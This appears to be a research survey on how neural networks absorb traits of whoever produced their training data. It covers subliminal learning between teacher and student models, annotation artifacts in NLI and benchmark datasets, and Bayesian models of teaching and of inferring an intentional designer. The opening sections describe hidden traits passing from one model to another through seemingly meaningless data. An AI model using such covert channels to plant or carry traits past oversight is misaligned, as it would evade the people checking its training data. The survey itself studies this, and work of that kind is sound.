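Cloud and colleagues prove that one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher if both had the same initial weights. The theorem does not give the size of this change, which varies a great deal in practice. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), preferences for animals passed to students in eight new kinds of task, but in the summarization task a preference for whales passed almost every time and a preference for giraffes never did.

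In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) dispute how general the effect is. In their experiments with open models, it was strongest for adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. It also depended on the *system prompt*, a standing instruction at the start of the input. They trained a Qwen model on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, with a system prompt that called the Qwen model ChatGPT. Under that prompt, the trained model mentioned wolves in up to 98% of its answers about favourite animals, compared with about 1% under its usual prompt. Llama 3.1 showed no effect.

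These results suggest that the effect is fragile in open models. They don't explain why Cloud and colleagues got stronger and more consistent results with OpenAI's models, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. They also don't cover another experiment by Cloud and colleagues, in which a small image classifier learned to recognise handwritten digits from a teacher's outputs, even though it was trained without digit images or scores for digits.

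### Taking on a trait without describing its source

The number lists contain evidence about the teacher. Someone with a copy of the base model could calculate how probable each list is under a prompt that mentions owls and under one that mentions cats, then apply Bayes' rule. Over thousands of lists, even tiny differences in probability would add up.

There is no sign that the student makes this inference about its teacher. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Cloud reports that neither the student nor the teacher that produced the numbers can match them to traits better than chance. Policy researcher Merve Hickok, quoted in the same article, suspects that meaningful references to the traits remained in the data. But then a student with a different base model should have picked up the traits too.

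Training resembles inference in that it searches for changes to the weights that make the lists more probable. One such change gives the student the teacher's preference for owls, and Nief and colleagues regard memorizing the pattern of digits as another. A student that acquires this preference need not represent the fact that the teacher had it, just as a child can pick up an accent without knowing where it comes from.

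A student can even pick up traces of how researchers produced its teacher's trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compares teachers given a trait by a prompt with teachers given one by a steering vector. Only the students trained on the steered teachers' data had activations that imitated the vector. An outsider can sometimes detect what a student has picked up. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues identified nearly every student's trait from its weights alone, including traits that did not show in the images the student helped to generate.

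Training data can thus pass on traits of the system that produced it to a model, whether or not the model can report those traits. This matters when one model writes the training data for another. It is much less clear that people who design tasks pass on their traits this way, because a person and a network don't share initial weights. The experiments give no reason to expect that a model trained on numbers typed by someone who loves owls would come to like owls.

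### What the models already knew

All the models that stated a hidden fact had already learned the relevant concepts from text. For example, GPT-3.5 could recognise Paris from distances because it knew where Paris is, and it could then use what it knew about French food. This knowledge could also override the evidence. When the hidden city was Ankara, the fine-tuned models answered Istanbul, even if they were trained on distances to nearby Turkish cities. Treutlein and colleagues therefore used only large and famous cities in the main experiment.

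They also tested whether the models were only recognising functions that they had often seen in text. GPT-3.5 could define functions with large arbitrary constants, such as x + 883, so it did not depend on familiar functions. It still needed to know addition and Python, the programming language in which it wrote its definitions.

A network trained from scratch only on distances might learn the relative positions of all the numbered cities, but it could not name Paris or answer a question about food. The coin networks also lack the vocabulary to describe the program that drew the coins, so their inability to describe it is no evidence that they have learned nothing about it. A network can take on a trait without such vocabulary, as the digit classifier did without ever being trained on text.

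## Annotation artifacts and the habits of dataset builders

A network can pick up the habits of the people who built its dataset from the way they wrote or collected the data. Researchers have studied this most closely in *natural language inference*, where a system classifies whether one sentence, the *hypothesis*, follows from another, the *premise*. If the premise is "Two dogs are running through a field", then the hypothesis "There are animals outdoors" must be true, so its label is *entailment*. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true, so its label is *neutral*. "The pets are sitting on a couch" is false, so its label is *contradiction*.

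These sentences come from the instructions for the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a 2015 dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs. Its builders took captions of photographs on Flickr as premises. They had *crowd workers*, people who do small paid tasks online, write three hypotheses for each caption: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. A later dataset, MultiNLI, uses the same method with premises from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other kinds of text.

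In this procedure, the worker is given the label before she writes the sentence. When she has to write something false, she looks for a quick way to do it. If her false sentences differ in style from her true ones, a system can partly predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Such a regularity is an *annotation artifact*, because it comes from how the builders worked and not from the task they intended.

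### Labels without the premise

Researchers look for artifacts with a *partial-input test*, in which they train a classifier on the hypotheses and their labels but withhold the premises. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used a simple classifier based only on words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly. Always giving the most common label would be right for only 34.3%, because each SNLI caption has one hypothesis of each kind. On MultiNLI's two test sets, the classifier scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common label.

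The words most typical of each label suggest how the workers went about it:

| Label | Telltale words in SNLI | Likely shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, animal, instrument, least | Replace a specific word or number with a vaguer one |
| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite, because | Add a detail or reason that the caption doesn't give |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | Negate the caption, put its people to sleep, or swap its dog for a cat |

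Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, found much the same words in a parallel study, and their classifier, which saw only the hypothesis, reached 69.0% accuracy on SNLI. In their counts, 88% of the hypotheses containing "sleeping" are contradictions. A classifier that gives each label a probability of one third has a log loss of 1.58 bits. If it instead gives contradiction 0.88 and the other two labels 0.06 each whenever "sleeping" appears, its expected loss on those sentences falls to about 0.65 bits. Training therefore rewards using this word, just as it rewards a coin network for using the right prior.

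The classifier combines many cues, and no single word accounts for much of its score. Each of the five words most typical of contradictions appears in at most 3.2% of the contradictions. Length also differs between the labels, with neutral hypotheses making up half of those with twelve or more words, presumably because added details make a sentence longer. Workers also seem to have written some entailments by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

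Gururangan and colleagues then tested three leading systems that read both sentences. The best one correctly labelled 93.4% of the SNLI pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, but only 72.7% of the pairs that classifier had got wrong. The gap suggests that the system relied heavily on artifacts. It must also have used the premises, because it could hardly have reached 72.7% on the second group from the hypotheses alone.

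### Habits, programs and general knowledge

A score above the baseline shows that the hypotheses carry information about the labels. It doesn't show that the workers' habits put it there. Poliak and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets, whose builders had obtained the hypotheses in different ways, and beat the most common label on six of them. The results for six of the ten show how much the scores vary:

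| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote them to order | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| SPR | A program filled in templates | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SciTail | Builders turned exam questions and answers into statements | 66.6% | 60.0% |
| FN+ | A program replaced words with supposed paraphrases | 61.1% | 57.5% |
| MPE | Builders simplified existing captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |
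| DPR | A program replaced a pronoun with a noun | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The gain was largest where workers wrote the sentences to order, but programs leave artifacts too. In FN+, a paraphrasing program's automatic replacements produced sentences such as "That is the way the system creations", which is ungrammatical and not entailed by the premise. Poliak and colleagues checked 100 hypotheses that their classifier had labelled correctly. Of the 50 entailed hypotheses, 88% were grammatical, compared with only 20% of the 50 that were not entailed. The classifier therefore probably used grammar as a cue, one that the faulty paraphrasing program had introduced.

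Much of the score on SPR seems to reflect knowledge of the world. Its hypotheses include "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", and anyone who knows what experts and campaigns are can label these without a premise. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias because the regularity also holds outside the dataset. The partial-input test alone can't distinguish it from bias caused by the builders' habits. For SNLI, those habits are the better explanation, because nothing about the world makes a sentence about a sleeping person false.

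### From the instructions to the cue

The cue "outdoors" began with SNLI's designers, who put "There are animals outdoors" in the instructions as an example of a true sentence. A worker who had read this and then received a caption about a guitarist on a beach could quickly write that a person was outdoors. Thousands of such sentences made "outdoors" more common among entailments than elsewhere, and the classifier learned to treat the word as evidence for entailment. Similarly, the instructions' example of a neutral sentence adds a purpose, "to catch a stick", and added purposes and reasons are typical of the workers' neutral sentences.

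Gururangan and colleagues suggested this explanation but did not test it. The captions describe photographs, many of them taken outside, so workers might have often written "outdoors" even without the example. To find out, someone would have to give similar workers the same instructions with different examples or none.

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, did this on a small scale for two other datasets. They asked ten graduate students in language processing to write questions from the original instructions, with or without the examples. In a task about the duration of events, "how long" appeared in 68% of the questions written with the examples and 38% of those written without them. In the other task, which tests whether a reader can work out whom a passage refers to, "what is the name" appeared in 32% of questions with the examples and 8% without. The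 examples thus caused much of the pattern, though "how long" is also a natural way to ask about duration.

In the published version of the duration dataset, all three instruction examples contain "how long", and so do 87.6% of the questions that workers wrote. Parmar and colleagues found similar repetition in 14 benchmarks, most of them for question answering. On average, 73% of a benchmark's instruction examples share one dominant pattern, which also appears in about 60% of the collected data. They looked only for short word patterns, so they may have missed other effects of the instructions.

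This moves part of the responsibility from the workers to the designers. Before these results, one could have read "outdoors" as a habit of the people who wrote the sentences. If the examples are responsible, it reflects a choice, probably an unconsidered one, by whoever wrote the instructions. The designers of the duration dataset wanted to test common sense about time, which doesn't require three questions that begin the same way. A network that learns this pattern has picked up a result of their choice without learning any more about what they wanted to test.

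The pattern can limit what a network learns. Parmar and colleagues trained one system only on arithmetic questions with the dominant pattern of their dataset, such as "how many yards" or "how many touchdowns". It scored 75.7 out of 100 on new questions with the pattern and 31.8 on the others. The difference disappeared when the training data included both kinds. On average across the datasets, larger models' scores dropped less than smaller models' scores on questions without the pattern.

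### Recognising the writer

A few people often write most of a dataset, so a network might also learn to tell the workers apart. Suppose one worker uses "not" only in contradictions, and another uses it equally often but only in neutral sentences. A classifier that knows who wrote a sentence with "not" could always label it correctly, while one that doesn't could only guess between the two labels.

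Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, tested whether such differences matter. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, on three datasets, with and without a tag identifying the worker who wrote each example. They also trained BERT to recognise the five most productive workers from the text alone. They scored this recognition with F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 when recognition is perfect.

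| Dataset | Workers | Accuracy without tag | Accuracy with tag | Recognition of top workers (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA, science questions | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | 0.8 for the most productive |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday knowledge | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | 0.76 to 0.91 |
| MultiNLI | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | Below 0.5 |

The gain on CommonsenseQA was small enough to be chance (p ≈ 0.12). BERT still recognized writers best on that dataset, so a network can identify a writer even when knowing the writer adds little to its accuracy. The recognition test doesn't show whether BERT relied on the writers' wording or on the subjects they wrote about.

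Geva and colleagues also trained BERT without certain workers' examples and then tested it on those examples. For five groups of less productive OpenBookQA workers, accuracy was 12 to 23 percentage points lower than on a random sample of the same size. Each group had written only about 40 to 130 questions, so the individual figures are imprecise, but accuracy was lower for all five. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell for some groups and rose for others.

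Geva and colleagues tested whether new workers had written harder questions by moving 10% to 30% of a productive worker's examples into the training set. This should help little if the remaining examples are hard in themselves. Accuracy on the remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but barely changed on MultiNLI. The network had therefore been missing something specific to the worker on the first two datasets, where a few people had written most of the questions.

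In the earlier example of the two employees who picked coins, a network could learn about the employees only if it read several strings from the same person together. The workers' sentences reveal more about their source than coin tosses do, and one question is often enough to identify the worker who wrote it. But ordinary training teaches a network to identify the worker only where this helps it predict the label.

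### Telling datasets apart by their pictures

Classifiers can also learn to tell which collection a photograph belongs to. In 2011, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros introduced a game called "Name That Dataset", in which a classifier has to identify the dataset a picture came from. Classifiers of the time did this well, and researchers responded by building larger and more varied collections. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the game with three of these collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. A modern network identified the right dataset for 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing. Twenty researchers who could browse as many labelled examples as they liked averaged 45.4%.

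Liu and He ruled out some uninteresting explanations. When they divided a single dataset at random into three parts, the network could memorize small training sets but did no better than guessing on new pictures. They also shrank every picture to 32 by 32 pixels, which should destroy technical traces such as those left by file compression. The network still reached 68.4% accuracy, so such traces could not explain most of the result.

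They also trained a network on the pictures without telling it which dataset each came from, then fitted a linear probe to its activations. The probe identified the dataset in 78.4% of cases. But a probe on a network trained on a fourth dataset, ImageNet, reached 76.2%. Most of the information therefore seems to come from general features that describe any picture, and the network did not need to have learned anything about the three collections.

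Some of the differences have little to do with the builders' habits. The YFCC pictures come from Flickr, where people share their own photographs, while DataComp draws on the whole web. Participants in the study associated YFCC with people and scenery, and DataComp with products on white backgrounds. Although the builders chose the source, Flickr's users decided what to photograph. Liu and He say that the exact cues remain largely unclear, and *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) is a later attempt to identify them. Researchers now use the same test on other material, including brain scans and licence plates, according to *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026).

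The test also works on text. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) reports that networks can tell which of several filtered collections of web text a passage came from, although people are poor at this. The differences remain detectable in the text a language model writes after training on one of the collections. The paper also describes a case in which the test misleads. Suppose two builders draw on the same two websites, but the first takes 70% of her text from the first site and the second takes 30% of hers from it. The best a classifier can do is assign every passage from the first site to the first builder and every passage from the second site to the second builder, which is right 70% of the time. It has then learned to recognise websites, while the builders differ only in how much they take from each, which no single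 passage reveals.

### Datasets written by machines

Language models now often do the work of crowd workers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions SNLI's workers had received, and had them write hypotheses for about a third of the training captions. A BERT-based classifier that saw only the hypotheses correctly labelled 86% to 96% of those written by the models, compared with 72% of those written by the workers. The models were also more repetitive than the workers. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in a training set of 133,629 pairs.

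Some of the cues again match the instructions. In all three language models' hypotheses, at least 87% of the uses of "outdoors" are in entailments. Llama's telltale words for neutral sentences include "Someone" and "catch", which both appear in the prompt's neutral example. This is unsurprising, since language models tend to copy features of the examples in their input.

A classifier trained on the workers' hypotheses did better on GPT-4's sentences (88%) than on new ones by the workers (72%). Proebsting and Poliak take this as a sign that GPT-4 produces artifacts similar to SNLI's. GPT-4 might have learned them from SNLI, which was probably in its training text, though it rarely reused the workers' wording. The shared instructions and captions may also explain the similarity. Whatever the cause, a classifier that transfers this well has learned something about how sentences written to these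 instructions look, and little that is particular to the workers.

Language models also have recognisable habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy hardly fell when they shuffled the words of each text, so much of the signal is in word choice alone. It also stayed above 90% when another language model had rephrased the texts, so some of the signal must be in their content.

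These habits affect tests that are still in use. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) audited 14 benchmarks with a classifier that uses six surface features of an answer, such as its length and number of negations. On TruthfulQA, a widely used test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods, the classifier separated true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy without access to the questions. Part of this accuracy may be legitimate, since the right response to a misconception is often a denial.

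Two benchmarks with machine-written falsehoods had the strongest artifacts. Namjoo and colleagues measured artifacts by the probability that the classifier scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Guessing would give 0.5. The probability was 0.973 for HaluEval QA, where false answers average 11.2 words and correct ones 2.3. It was 0.821 for MedHallu, which pairs conclusions from medical papers with falsehoods written by a language model. It was 0.715 for TruthfulQA and close to 0.5 for some other benchmarks.

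### Filtering the artifacts out

Builders can try to delete the examples whose labels are easy to guess from artifacts. A common method is *adversarial filtering*, in which simple classifiers repeatedly predict the labels and the builder removes the examples they predict most easily. Namjoo and colleagues applied a version called AFLite to TruthfulQA. Cutting the benchmark from 790 pairs of answers to 476 lowered the figure of 0.715 to 0.603, so much of the artifact remained. Their own method, which removes the pairs that most reinforce the six features, lowered it to 0.528 with the same number of pairs left. The comparison favours their method because the audit uses the same six features, and they warn that other cues may survive.

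The cleaning changed what classifiers learned. Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write new pairs in which the false answer has the surface features of a typical true one. After training on the full benchmark, a classifier built on the activations of Llama 3.2 chose the true answer in 26.7% of these pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. After training on the cleaned version, it did so in 45.0%. On pairs written without this trick, the classifier did about equally well after training on the full benchmark (63.4%) or the cleaned version (61.1%).

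Deleting examples can also create artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a builder removed every contradiction containing "no", the word would remain only in entailments and neutral sentences, and would count as evidence against contradiction. They suggest balancing cues across the labels instead. A filtered dataset also still reflects people's choices, including the choice of filter.

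### From a cue to a model of the builder

The classifier that scored 67.0% on SNLI consists of little more than numerical weights for words and pairs of words. It can't represent a worker or her wish to finish quickly, so a high score on a partial-input test can't show that a system models the people who built the dataset. A larger network might model them, but showing that would require other evidence. A network can also use the worker tags in Geva and colleagues' experiment without such a model, by treating each tag as a switch between sets of word statistics.

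Artifacts are part of the generating process, which in these datasets includes people with habits. A model of those people would help predict their choices in situations where the network has no data, which word statistics don't do. For example, someone who knows that crowd workers are in a hurry can guess, before reading any of their sentences, that they will write many false ones by adding "not".

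One could look for this by having the same people build two datasets. Suppose fifty workers write both hypotheses for captions and multiple-choice questions about science. A network trains on both kinds of work from forty-nine of them but only on the hypotheses from the fiftieth, with each example tagged by author. Researchers then test it on the fiftieth worker's science questions, once with her tag and once with another worker's. If the network is more accurate with her tag, it has carried something about her from the hypotheses to the questions. The two tasks would need separate instructions and source texts, because shared ones could explain the transfer.

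Nobody appears to have run this experiment with human writers, though some work comes close. *The Multi-Agent Behavior Dataset* (2021) sets the task of imitating a new annotator's way of labelling mouse videos from a few examples, but the behaviours to label stay the same. Statistical models can also estimate a worker's reliability across several tasks, according to the review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), but reliability is a single trait and reveals little about how someone writes. *Who and What?* (2026) studies how annotators differ in their labels and finds effects that seem specific to the dataset, the annotators and the task, which is some reason to expect weak transfer.

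Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise which of four language models had written an answer. They trained it on answers to one collection of prompts and tested it on answers to others, from synthetic textbooks to real conversations with users. It was right 88% to 99% of the time, so each model's habits carry over to new material. But Sun and colleagues did not test whether knowing the writer helps a system solve a new task set by the same writer.

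Even a positive result with the fifty workers would need careful interpretation. If the fiftieth worker likes the word "never" in anything false, the network could carry that preference over without representing anything else about her. The result would be more informative if her habit took a different form in each task. For instance, she might save effort by negating captions in one and writing very short wrong answers in the other. The network would have to link these two habits to predict the second from the first. It could do so by representing her as someone who saves effort, or just by learning that those of the other forty-nine workers who negated captions also wrote short wrong answers.

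## Modelling a task distribution and modelling an intentional designer

Someone who predicts a crowd worker's behaviour from her wish to save effort takes what Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, calls the *intentional stance*. The predictor treats something as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act on them.

Dennett contrasts this with two other ways of predicting. Someone taking the *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from the laws of physics and what it is made of. Someone taking the *design stance* assumes that the thing will work as designed, which is how people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

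A network that has learned the statistics of the two-coin program can forecast its tosses. Someone who takes the intentional stance towards the programmer can also predict what she would have written in other circumstances. She wants to detect loaded coins, so if she heard that cheats had switched to coins with a bias of 0.6, she would probably add such coins to her program. *discovering agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar example. A thermostat doesn't adapt if someone rebuilds the heater to cool the room, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat.

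A model of an intentional designer predicts how the tasks would differ if her aims or knowledge were different. A system with such a model can also draw conclusions from what she left out.

### Three ways to come by the number 20

Suppose a learner knows that a rule is either "multiples of ten up to 100" or "even numbers up to 100", with equal probability. It then receives 20 as an example of a number that fits the rule. Both rules allow 20, so the strength of this evidence depends on how the number was chosen.

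In *weak sampling*, someone picks a number from 1 to 100 at random and then checks whether it fits the rule. The chance of picking 20 is 1/100 under either rule, so the example gives no evidence about which is right. Tenenbaum (1999), in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, considers weak sampling a natural assumption when chance or the learner picks the objects and a teacher only labels them.

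In *strong sampling*, somebody draws at random from the numbers that fit the rule. There are ten multiples of ten and fifty even numbers, so the chance of 20 is 1/10 under the first rule and 1/50 under the second. For several independent draws that all fit the rule,

P(examples | rule) = 1 / (size of the rule)^(number of examples)

Tenenbaum calls the resulting preference for small rules the *size principle*. One example that is a multiple of ten favours the multiples-of-ten rule by a factor of 5, and four such examples favour it by a factor of 625.

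People seem to reason like this. Tenenbaum, in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, showed eight people random examples of an unknown rule and asked them to rate whether other numbers would fit. After seeing 60, 80, 10 and 30, they rated multiples of ten near 1 and other numbers near 0, although "even numbers" fits the examples too. After seeing only 60, they gave much less clear-cut ratings. A Bayesian model with the size principle fit the ratings with an R² of 0.91, compared with 0.74 for a model that only checked whether each rule allowed the examples.

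A teacher doesn't draw at random. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, assume that she favours examples that would lead the learner to the right rule:

P(teacher shows example | rule) ∝ P(learner believes rule | example)^α

The exponent α determines how strictly she picks the best examples, and Shafto and colleagues set it to 1. Suppose she imagines a learner that assumes examples are drawn at random from the numbers that fit the rule. After seeing the number 20, this learner would assign a probability of 5/6 to the multiples of ten and 1/6 to the even numbers. After seeing 22, it would be certain of the even numbers.

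If her rule is the multiples of ten, all ten examples are equally good, and she shows 20 with probability 1/10. If her rule is the even numbers, forty examples each have a weight of 1 and the other ten, including 20, each have a weight of 1/6. The weights add up to 41⅔, so she shows 20 with probability (1/6)/41⅔, or 1/250.

| Source of the example | Chance of 20 if multiples of ten | Chance of 20 if even numbers | Evidence ratio |
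|---|---|---|---|
| Any number from 1 to 100 | 1/100 | 1/100 | 1 |
| Random member of the rule | 1/10 | 1/50 | 5 |
| Helpful teacher | 1/10 | 1/250 | 25 |

The increase from 5 to 25 comes from examples the teacher could have shown but didn't. If the rule were "even numbers", she could have made that clear by showing 22, so its absence is evidence against that rule.

A teacher who knows the learner reasons this way has even more reason to avoid 20 when teaching the even numbers. The ratio then rises to 105, and to 425 after another round of such reasoning. Shafto and colleagues repeat the calculation until the answer stops changing. In this case, a teacher of the even numbers ends up never showing a multiple of ten, so a single example identifies the rule.

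The intentional model also applies to teachers the learner has never met. A teacher who wanted to hide the even-number rule would show only multiples of ten, so the chance of 20 would be 1/10 under both rules and the ratio would fall to 1. A teacher of the even numbers who doesn't know that the learner is also considering multiples of ten has no reason to avoid 20, so the ratio is 5. A learner can derive both ratios from the teacher's aims and knowledge, but one who relied only on a record of the numbers helpful teachers have shown would get 25 in every case.

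Shafto and colleagues tested their model with 73 students, using a game in which the rule is a rectangle on a board. Students acting as teachers saw the rectangle and marked two points to help a learner find it. After adjusting for area, 87% of the points they placed inside it were in the corners, compared with 50% expected from random placement. Nearly all the points they placed outside it were close to the edge. Students who believed a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with the points in the corners, while students who had picked the points themselves did not. The "teacher's" points actually came from preset patterns, so the first group's answers reflect only their beliefs about the source. However, the two groups saw different points.

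When the rules are richer, teaching has a more visible effect on the examples. In *Pedagogical learning* (2017), people taught patterns in strings of characters by giving strings that did or did not match. Their examples came in clusters, so they were neither independent nor exchangeable, and de Finetti's theorem doesn't apply to them. The clusters can make learning much easier for a learner that takes them into account.

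### What children infer from a short lesson

Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011), in *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, tested whether young children draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves out. They built a toy from plastic pipes with four hidden functions: it could squeak, light up, play notes, and show children their own faces reversed in mirrors. In the first experiment, 85 children aged four and five each played with the toy after one of four introductions.

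The experimenter told the first group of children that she would show them how her toy worked, then made it squeak twice. She gave the second group the same demonstration but then broke off, saying she had forgotten to write something down. With the third group, she pretended to have just found the toy and to make it squeak by accident. She showed the fourth group none of the toy's functions. She then encouraged all the children to find out how the toy worked and left them to play.

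| | Taught | Interrupted | Accident | No demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 25 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Seconds of play | 119 | 180 | 133 | 206 |
| Different kinds of action | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| Share of play spent on the squeaker | 68% | 53% | 38% | – |
| Other functions found, out of three | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 1.15 |

Bonawitz and colleagues explain this with the same model of teaching. A knowledgeable teacher who is free to continue would show every function, so a lesson that shows only one is evidence that there are no others. If something cuts the lesson short, or the adult knows nothing about the toy, showing only one function isn't evidence against others. The interrupted group is the most informative comparison because those children heard the same words and saw the same actions as the taught children. However, the statistical tests compared the taught children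 with the other three groups combined, so they don't establish a difference between the taught and interrupted groups.

The second experiment involved 64 children, some of whom only overheard the lesson. On average, children who were taught directly found 0.50 of the other functions, those who overheard a lesson to another child found 0.75, those who overheard the same lesson to their own parent found 1.31, and those who saw the experimenter make the toy squeak for her own enjoyment found 1.00. A teacher adapts a lesson to what her pupil knows, so a lesson to another child is a better guide to the toy than a lesson to an adult, who may already know some of its functions or have no interest in them. Bonawitz and colleagues concede that children may simply have paid less attention when the pupil was their parent, although these children learned about the squeaker as well as the others did.

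The taught children's conclusion was reasonable but false, since the toy had three more functions. They took the experimenter for a helpful teacher, but she had deliberately not behaved like one.

A simpler explanation is that children learn from experience that there is usually little left to discover after an adult explains how something works. This rule explains the taught group's behaviour, but it needs separate exceptions for interrupted lessons and lessons given to adults. Both exceptions follow from assuming that the teacher wants her pupil to know about the toy. Choosing between the explanations means deciding whether the children learned several separate reactions or inferred the teacher's goal.

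### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this choice into a calculation. They describe a *device* by how it reacts to each input and an *agent* by the goal that it pursues. An observer starts with a probability of one half for each kind of explanation, averages over all the devices and all the agents under consideration, and applies Bayes' rule:

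P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agents) / (P(behaviour | agents) + P(behaviour | devices))

They borrow three examples from Dennett. For a falling stone, the device explanation is better, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple. Their game-playing computer is the part of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that picks moves without searching ahead. Described as a device, it is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while its goal, winning at Go, takes only a few words to state.

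The test case is a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be an agent, which tries to reach one of the balloons, or a device, which reacts only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. A device can face 24 possible situations. Both may make errors at an unknown rate.

Suppose the triangle makes ten moves straight to the red balloon, and each is the only best move. In Orseau and colleagues' formulas for the agent explanation, the red goal has a weight of 1/4, and ten correct moves out of ten have a probability of 1/11 when averaged over all error rates, so the product is 1/44. For the device explanation, the nine moves into empty cells have a combined probability of 1/220, and the move into the balloon, which is a new situation, has a probability of 1/4, so the product is 1/880. The observer therefore favours the agent explanation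 by 20 to 1. If the triangle instead carries on past the balloon for another ten empty cells, with no other balloon ahead, the observer favours the device explanation by a factor of thousands.

The result depends on the observer, who chooses the possible goals, the possible devices and their priors. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that Orseau and colleagues tried the method only in small grids. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents by their behaviour, even in principle, since the same behaviour can generally be described as that of many different agents.

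An observer could also apply the method to a stream of tasks, treating each task as an action by whoever set it. For the two-coin program, the device explanation would be better, because a few lines of code predict every feature of the output and adding a purpose would only make the description longer.

### Fixed and varying designers

Whether training favours a model of the designer is a separate question, because training scores a network only on its forecasts. The answer below is derived from the loss function, not from an experiment.

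Suppose a helpful teacher plays 5,000 rounds of the number game, half with the rule "multiples of ten" and half with the rule "even numbers". In each round, a network sees her example, predicts the rule, and then sees the correct answer. When the rule is "multiples of ten", all 2,500 examples are multiples of ten. When the rule is "even numbers", only about 100 are, because she shows a multiple of ten just 4% of the time. So when the example is a multiple of ten, such as 20, the rule is "multiples of ten" in 2,500 of about 2,600 rounds, or 96%.

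A network that learns this frequency has an average loss of 0.12 bits per round, the lowest possible for a forecast from the example alone. A network that treated her examples as random draws would lose 0.18 bits, so training rewards a network for adjusting to the teacher. It doesn't reward the network for representing her wish to help, because she is the same in every round and the weights can encode the effects of her choices as a constant. A model of her aims would help if she changed them later, but training before the change wouldn't reward the network for having one.

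Now suppose there are two designers, equally common. One is the helpful teacher, and the other draws examples at random from the rule. Each input contains several finished rounds by one of them, followed by an example from the same designer in a new round. When the rule is the even numbers, the teacher shows a multiple of ten in 4% of rounds and the other designer does so in 20%. With no finished rounds, the best evidence ratio for 20 is about 8. After ten finished rounds in which the rule was the even numbers and no multiple of ten appeared, the odds are 6 to 1 that the designer is the teacher, and the ratio rises to 16. If a multiple of ten appeared in one of those ten rounds, the ratio is still about 8.

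Inferring the designer now improves the forecasts, by at most the information that the finished rounds carry about the new one. The experiments on inferring a prior from example datasets showed that networks can use such information, and tags that identify crowd workers gave a similar, small benefit.

The network still only has to work out whether 4% or 20% applies here, and an internal switch with two settings would do. Knowing the designers' aims becomes useful when they keep setting new kinds of task. With three possible aims and a thousand kinds of task, a switch would need 3,000 separate sets of frequencies, and the network would have seen little data for many of them. A network that could work out what someone with a given aim would do in a new kind of task could forecast well from the start. So the loss favours an intentional model most when designers differ, the input shows which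 designer is at work, and designers the network has already seen set new kinds of task.

### Authors and partners that differ

Text on the web comes close to meeting these conditions, because its authors differ and a single document usually has one author or a few. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that language models infer something about authors for this reason. On his account, writers have beliefs and desires, form an intention to communicate, and put it into words. The model receives only the words, but to continue a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient", it has to predict what else someone who believes this would say.

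Andreas illustrates this with an artificial encyclopedia. One type of author believes a set of statements A, a second type believes a different set B, and a third believes both. Each article lists ten statements by one author, without a label for the author's type. He trained an LSTM on 10,000 articles. A linear probe on its state at the fifth symbol identified the author's type in 98% of new articles. When he set the initial state to the average state for the first type, 89% of the generated text was of that type.

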